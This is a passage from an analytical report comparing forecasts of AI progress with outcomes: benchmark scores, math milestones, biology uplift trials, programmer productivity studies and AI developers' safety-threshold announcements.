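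Failing to extend the trend can't fully explain the crowd's errors. The curve-fitting forecast by Pimpale and colleagues (described in the section on back-tests) gave 66% for January 2026 even with the best scaffolds, hardly better than the crowd's 62%. The two forecasts also had nearly the same error on SWE-bench Verified, where curve-fitting gave 87%. On RE-Bench, the crowd's forecast of 1.1 was much better than the curve-fitting forecast of 0.73.

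Some respondents also gave an 80% range for each benchmark. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average was 81%, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. However, fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and they were probably the most careful ones. Their ranges for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the result only 58% of the time. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion.

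Respondents also gave the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would go up during 2025. Under its 2023 safety policy, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
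| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

Epoch AI fairly calls this a mixed record. The forecasts on the three settled questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each. Respondents missed on weapons mainly because they doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training, which the next section discusses. Three questions are very few, and OpenAI decides its own ratings, so respondents were partly forecasting how cautious the company would be. Still, these are the only questions in the survey that resemble what a safety policy needs to know, and respondents did much better on benchmarks.

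### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its second round, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI progress, joined the panel in August 2025 and later published the answers alongside the outcomes. Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average for every group, but the record was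 already 53% at the end of 2025.

At least seven months before the expert panel made its forecasts, respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Most of the experts gave a lower number, even though they had more evidence and a later deadline.

Experts, superforecasters and the public forecast time horizons in a later round, which opened on April 20, 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the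 other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings. With 8.4 months left in the year, the experts' median forecast implied one doubling every seven months, which is METR's old long-run estimate. One doubling every four months would have put the forecast above six hours, roughly what Todd predicted.

The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success to arrive in 2030. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so at the pace implied by their short-run forecast it would arrive in about September 2027. The medians of two separate questions need not be exactly consistent, because different people can be in the middle each time, but a gap of two years or more is hard to explain that way. The experts seem to have extended a trend for the near date and then relied on a general sense that such advances take a long time.

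### Problems with no score to extrapolate

The largest forecasting errors concern math problems that nobody had solved. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences. The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd gives the respondents' median date for AI solving a long-open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, as about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

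OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* describes the continuing argument among mathematicians about the credit. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November, and a computer checked it line by line. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers the proof and several other results from the same ten days. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, and it took less than two years to settle.

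Other groups were less wrong, though none was close.

| Who forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus users | From October 2024 | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | August 2025 or later | 7% by December 2027 |

Some of these people were answering different questions. The experts' figures, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), are for AI solving a Millennium problem or helping substantially, which is the easiest version to satisfy. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the proofs of 2026 may not settle the question for some time. Only 17 people had forecast on the Metaculus question, and they gave a 26.5% chance that its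 conditions would be met before 2030.

The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less, so the median of 60% describes few experts' views. The LEAP forecast was poor but not absurd, since an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, and it is much easier to defend than a median of 2054.

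Experts in a subject can also forecast badly. The Chinese outlet DeepTech reports in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) that a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, publicly guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

Todd attributes being so far off to having expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, which FrontierMath tests, and having a new idea. No benchmark measured that gap, so people had to guess its size, and they guessed it would take AI decades to cross.

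### Ajeya Cotra, twice

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, answered the AI Digest survey on December 13, 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and came third. In January 2026, Cotra reviewed those answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found they had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue (a forecast of $17 billion against an actual figure of about $30.5 billion). Cotra remarked that this was the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness.

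In the same post, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record then was a little under five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that would lead to just under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few more because the recent pace might be faster. Cotra also forecast that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169.

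Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the first of these, the forecast of 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, so Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, relied more on the raw results. METR's suite then had 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 24-hour forecast was almost certainly too low, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure by how much.

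The ECI forecast is easier to check. Cotra extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year, which most people would have considered a bold forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above Cotra's median, or about four months of progress. Changes in the index may explain part of the difference.

Cotra also listed things AI would probably not be able to do by the end of 2026. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The proofs of that autumn make this prediction look wrong, though "from scratch" is debatable, since VentureBeat notes that human researchers still supplied the initial strategies.

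### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described step by step how AI might automate AI research within about two years. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared how fast each predicted quantity had actually moved with its pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

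One of the scenario's worst misses was its forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project first published, which contained an error.

The 0.65 is an average that gives equal weight to each category of prediction. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and the project didn't want those to dominate. That seems reasonable, though the same record could be reported as anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.84, depending on the method.

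In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the figure to between 0.7 and 0.9, and the project used 0.75 for its own planning. At 0.75, something the scenario put a year away takes 16 months. But the project had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the grading, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

Even so, a scenario that many readers thought wild was more accurate than the median mathematics forecast from a thousand or more AI researchers. Todd points out that the scenario was meant to show the most likely course of events, not the median one. When a forecaster sees a long tail of possible delays, the most likely date comes before the median date, so progress could be expected to run somewhat behind the scenario.

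Others also lowered their expectations in 2025. After GPT-5 came out that summer, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the year had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible. In 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on the same blog, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above the author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again after the author had already raised them.

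The error has changed direction at least twice. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low, forecasts for 2025 were mixed, with some clearly too high, and forecasts for 2026 have been too low so far. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress rests mostly on the 2026 forecasts, which support it better than the 2025 forecasts do.

Grading forecasts early, as Todd did in October 2026 and Cotra did in March, can confirm underestimates but not overestimates. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong at any time during the year, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Todd does mention one forecast that may turn out too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue. The margins on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are so wide that this bias hardly matters there, but it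 matters more for the general claim about everyone.

### Why the forecasts missed

Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, predicted progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. The LEAP results fit this explanation well, because the experts' median time horizon implies exactly the old doubling time, more than a year after the pace had changed. Cotra's 24-hour forecast also leaned toward the old trend, but less strongly.

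Doubt about a new trend doesn't explain the forecasting errors of 2022, when there was no new trend. It also doesn't explain the ECI forecast of 169, which assumed the fast trend and was still about four months behind. Hedging between two trends can be sensible, and a forecaster who did so for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have beaten the crowd.

Todd also admits that he extrapolated percentages in a straight line. Going from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, as does going from 10% to 20%, so on an S-shaped curve the two gains represent about the same amount of progress. People who see a score rise from 2% to 4% tend to expect 6% next.

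One can use FrontierMath to check how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 knew that the score had reached 40.7% at the end of 2025 and wanted to predict the September score. They could extend the past year's gain in either percentage points or odds, and measure that gain from the score before o3 or the score after it.

| Score taken for December 2024 | Equal gain in points | Equal gain in odds |
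|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Forecasting in odds comes very close in the top row, but in the bottom row it agrees with the straight-line method, and both fall about 40 points short. The two rows start a week apart. Extrapolating in a straight line is therefore a mistake, but avoiding it would have helped only forecasters who also counted o3 as part of the trend rather than as the starting point.

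AI Digest's respondents mostly followed AI progress closely already and expected dramatic change, and they forecast benchmark scores well. But within that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later, and if anything slightly less. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no link in its 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

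Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had probably never thought about the question for long. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which suggests that opinions were not very firm. Uneven response rates are a less likely explanation, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that wording also has a large effect on the answers to such surveys.

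Differences in effort would explain much of why some groups forecast better than others. Steinhardt suspected this in 2023, when experts who made formal forecasts, with some money at stake, did far better than those Steinhardt had heard in informal conversation. But the groups that did best also had the shortest lead times. AI Digest asked about the coming year, the 2022 tournament about two or three years ahead, and AI Impacts about decades. Nobody has asked all of these groups the same questions over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the forecasters and how much from how far ahead they were forecasting.

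## Forecasts of biological knowledge and of practical help to people

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI models will score on tests, but they have overestimated how much the same models help people. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without one. The contrast is clearest in biology, where forecasters predicted both models' scores on a virology test and beginners' performance in a laboratory with models advising them.

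### The virology test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can give the advice virologists ask colleagues for when an experiment fails. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test's 322 questions. Virologists drew them from their own work, and most include an image. Other experts reviewed each question, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

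Virologists answering questions matched to their specialities averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. This result also surprised SecureBio. Each question's correct answer is the one a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have read enough of the field to reproduce its consensus better than any one specialist.

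Some months before o3 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people when AI would do this well. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the respondents as 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The survey listed thirteen things that AI models might become able to do, and asked when each would happen and how each would change the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. One of the thirteen was matching the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test.

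*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then measured virologists' performance and found that o3 could already match the top team in April 2025. The ability was only months away when respondents made their forecasts, and the median was more than five years too late. Models had probably also reached another of the thirteen abilities, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

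The respondents had to guess both the score of a strong human team and the score of the best model, and researchers measured the human teams only after the survey. In SecureBio's results, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, scored higher than the median virologist. Much of the error therefore probably came from misjudging what models could already do, and faster progress than expected may account for only part of it.

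The risk estimates depended on this ability. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. To hold both views consistently, a person must think the condition has at most a one in five chance of being met, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Such a person should have raised their estimate about fivefold on learning that o3 had met the condition.

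Forecasters don't seem to have raised their estimate of the risk. After August 2025 the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters about nearly the same risk, and their median was again 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Because the two panels were different, this is weak evidence that the test score seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it.

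### Beginners in a laboratory

The 77 forecasters were asked to predict the result of an experiment on beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomized trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. A random group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biological requests.

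Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Three core tasks, which used a harmless virus, represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

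Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute collected them before the results were known. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
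| The trial's own planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters did best and virologists worst, with the medians for the 30 biosecurity experts in between. Virologists might have been expected to know how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the order held in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the answers.

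The virologists' forecasts look better when judged by the relative improvement from using the models. Their medians imply that models would make success a third more likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the success rate. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how often beginners would succeed without any AI, by a factor of nearly five.

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with models and five without, so chance had a lot of influence on the result. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the result and the 27% forecast. If the true success rate with AI models were 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in fewer than one in 250 trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group could be right, because at that rate five or fewer of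 76 people would succeed in about one in eleven trials.

The forecasters were less clearly wrong about the uplift itself. Their overall medians imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which falls within Hong and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models more than doubling a beginner's chances, but also with models cutting them by three-quarters. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

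Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

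Some of the error in the forecasts may come from small errors on each task compounding when a person must complete several. The same effect made exact-match test scores hard to predict. A person with a 65% chance at each of three independent tasks completes all three 27% of the time. At 50% per task, this falls to 12.5%, and at 40% to 6.4%. These three percentages are close to the two forecasts and the measured result for the internet group. A forecaster who estimated 50% per task when the true rate was 40% would overestimate the chance of completing all three by nearly a factor of two. The real tasks were not independent, and they differed in difficulty. More than half of participants completed one of them, and fewer than a fifth completed either of the others.

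Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also predicted the success rate in a repeat of the trial. Their median was 7% for people using 2026 models and 11% for people using 2030 models. With 77 people in a group, a 7% success rate would mean only one or two more successes than in 2025, and chance alone would move the result by about three percentage points either way.

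The trial also gives some support to the AI Digest respondents who had doubted that OpenAI would raise its weapons rating in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, but the trial that summer found little sign that models could help beginners much.

### Experienced programmers

Programming should be easier to forecast, because the forecasters use the tools at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers, who worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models.

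Before each task was assigned, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the overall result, and paid them more for accurate answers. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their average predictions and the result come to:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
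| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown had a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, so even the smallest slowdown in that range was far from any of the predictions. The programmers could predict fairly well how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the effect of the tools, and weeks of using them barely changed their minds.

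The models in this trial were already on sale, so nobody had to guess how fast AI would improve, which makes the error harder to excuse than a missed benchmark forecast. For the same reason, the result is limited evidence about later models, as Becker and colleagues stress. They thought more reliable models could speed up the same people, and that programmers on smaller or less familiar projects might already benefit.

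In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning programmers' result is close to the 24% reduction that participants in the first trial had predicted. If the result is reliable, that prediction was wrong when they made it but nearly right a few months later.

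METR doesn't have much trust in the estimates from its late 2025 experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others had refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people and tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true benefit is larger than it estimated, and it is redesigning the study. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten a lot, so programmers seem to have had some idea by then of where the tools would help.

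Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they still rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. The median was 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for the March 2027 forecast. The respondents were mostly different people in different jobs from those in the trial, and value isn't the same as speed, so the answers don't directly contradict the trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. The 2027 forecast will be hard to score because the obvious comparison is another survey.

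### Why the forecasts of help were too high

The usual explanation for the laboratory result is that tests measure knowledge and leave out hands-on skill. Good evidence supports this. On eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models let people with limited training match or beat experts on such tasks. In the laboratory, both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

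The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. One core task was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from an experienced colleague, yet 55% of the internet group completed it. In the group with AI models, 69% completed it, which was the clearest sign of uplift in the trial. The models were least useful on a task that required working out which materials to use, which seems to depend on knowledge. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers on it.

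Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and also found that the advice was often incorrect, though 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the gap between test scores and practical help should shrink as models improve, and the 7% forecast for a repeat with 2026 models may be too low. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists shouldn't count on inexperience to stop people, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

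People may also use the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and some barely used it afterwards. But participants in this group who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better on the one task common enough to analyse. This is a weak test, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Similarly, the programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

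Sample size explains the wide range of possible uplift in the laboratory, but not why the success rate was far below what almost everyone predicted. The programmers' trial had only 16 participants, yet its interval excluded all the predictions.

Another possible explanation is that people expect treatments to work. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters overestimate the effects of interventions in social science too, so some of the error may have nothing to do with AI. The planners of the laboratory trial also overestimated the effect, even though they had run pilot tests.

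Differences between the questions would also make the errors differ. The virology survey asked for a date years ahead, so unexpectedly fast progress could only make the forecasts too late. Both trials asked about models that already existed, so faster progress couldn't affect the answer much. There were only three forecasting exercises, and a cleaner comparison would have the same people predict both a model's test score and its uplift.

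### From a test score to harm

A safety argument that starts from a test score has to connect what the model knows to what a person can do with it, and then to the chance that someone causes harm. Until recently, if a model knew less than experts did, developers could argue from test scores alone that it would not help a beginner much. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior researchers, points out in a post for METR (2026) that models now beat experts on most of the biology tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger on their own. A developer who trusted the median forecast and planned to have safeguards ready when models matched the top virologists would have been more than five years late.

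A high score doesn't establish danger either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which places its model among the best on the virology test, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests more than knowledge, using tasks that require several stages and the use of software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. In a related experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran working instructions for a laboratory robot. This matters for the argument about hands-on skill, because a model that controls the equipment doesn't need a person with that skill.

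Estimates of how much harm would follow from uplift depend on expert judgement, and those collected so far are hard to reconcile. The experts in the virology survey put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched a top team on a test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which seems far worse. The later panel thought that if a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the risk would rise only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Perhaps the first group treated the test as a sign of many other abilities, or perhaps such small probabilities are too rough to compare, in which case a safety argument should not rely on a twofold or threefold difference between them.

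The errors can also offset each other. Someone who underestimates how fast test scores will rise, and overestimates how much each point helps people, may arrive at a reasonable estimate of the risk by luck. Correcting only one of the two errors then makes the estimate worse. After o3's result, correcting only the score would have raised the estimate to 1.5%. After the laboratory trial, forecasters corrected for the lack of uplift and their median estimate fell to 0.2%, although the trial had tested models from mid-2025 and couldn't rule out a doubling.

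Developers also can't simply replace test scores with trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. It covered beginners following established methods, and Righetti expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be much harder to design. Participants may also do worse than people outside a trial, who have more time to learn and can use tools that others later build on the models.

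Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how well the tests that developers use for every model predict practical help. Forecasters would record their predictions before each trial. Developers would build safeguards before a trial showed that they were needed. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

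## What developers said to expect before testing their own models

Developers know things about their coming models that outside forecasters don't, such as the training recipe and the scores of early snapshots, so their warnings should be among the best forecasts available. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that a coming model might cross a capability threshold, and each time the company applied the stronger safeguards to a later model. Most of this apparently perfect record is very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

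### The model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic published its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At the time, the company's safety policy used an earlier version of its CB-1 threshold, which covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. A model that reached this threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters against dangerous answers and stronger protection against model theft.

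Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well short of the threshold. In one trial, beginners planning how to acquire a biological weapon did somewhat better with a model's help, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved in every area tested and was starting to match or beat people on some biology tests. Anthropic concluded that there was a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards." It gave no percentage, and because it keeps some of its test thresholds secret, outsiders couldn't work out how close the model was.

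Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept open the option of returning to weaker safeguards.

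The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 don't show whether the February remark was right, because after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found the protections necessary, partly to get practice. Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4, and found that it did not approach the threshold. If "our next model" meant Sonnet 4, the warning was wrong.

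The underlying question is also unsettled. A year after the remark, Anthropic still reported "high uncertainty" in its *Risk Report* (2026) about whether its models under ASL-3 met the threshold.

### OpenAI on biology

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in its safety policy. A model at this level could meaningfully help novices with some relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's o3 was still below it. OpenAI worded its forecast more firmly than Anthropic did, but didn't specify a date or the number of models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach the level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025).

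About a month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told reporters the same thing. OpenAI then treated GPT-5 as High for the same reason.

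OpenAI forecast that models would reach a capability level, then applied that level's safeguards without claiming that any model had reached it. The forecast may have been wrong. The best outside evidence is Active Site's laboratory trial that same summer, which found little sign that leading models helped beginners but was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

The short lead time also makes the notice hard to judge as a forecast. OpenAI tests its frontier models during training, so by mid-June its staff may well have seen partial results for ChatGPT agent. If they had, the notice was closer to an early report than to a forecast. OpenAI didn't mention any results for unreleased models in the notice, so outsiders can't tell.

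### OpenAI on cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity, but that the company expected models to do so "in the near future." A model counts as High if it can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy attacks on companies or industrial sites. On December 10, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI added that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

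In its December notice, OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August (GPT-5) to 76% in November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). These were past results, and OpenAI didn't name a score at which it would consider a model High. This test probably couldn't have provided such a threshold for long, because another gain of that size would put the score above 100%.

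The next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, came out later in December. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes it as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. OpenAI had said only that each new model "could" reach High, so no single model's result could have contradicted its forecast.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, eight weeks after the December notice. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex system card* describes it as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Again, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this caveat in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity." His post implies that the forecast came true, but the system card leaves this open.

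### Astra

In its August 2026 notice about Astra, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. This is the only notice after which the developer concluded that its model had met the threshold. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, only six months earlier.

When OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1, its evidence was much closer to the threshold's definition than a score on a set of exercises would be. According to OpenAI, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It did something similar with a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user account to full control, and it found and used two unknown flaws while taking one of OpenAI's benchmarks. The decision still took some judgement, because the definition refers to "many"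 critical systems and OpenAI described only a few, but the findings showed that the model could carry out this kind of attack.

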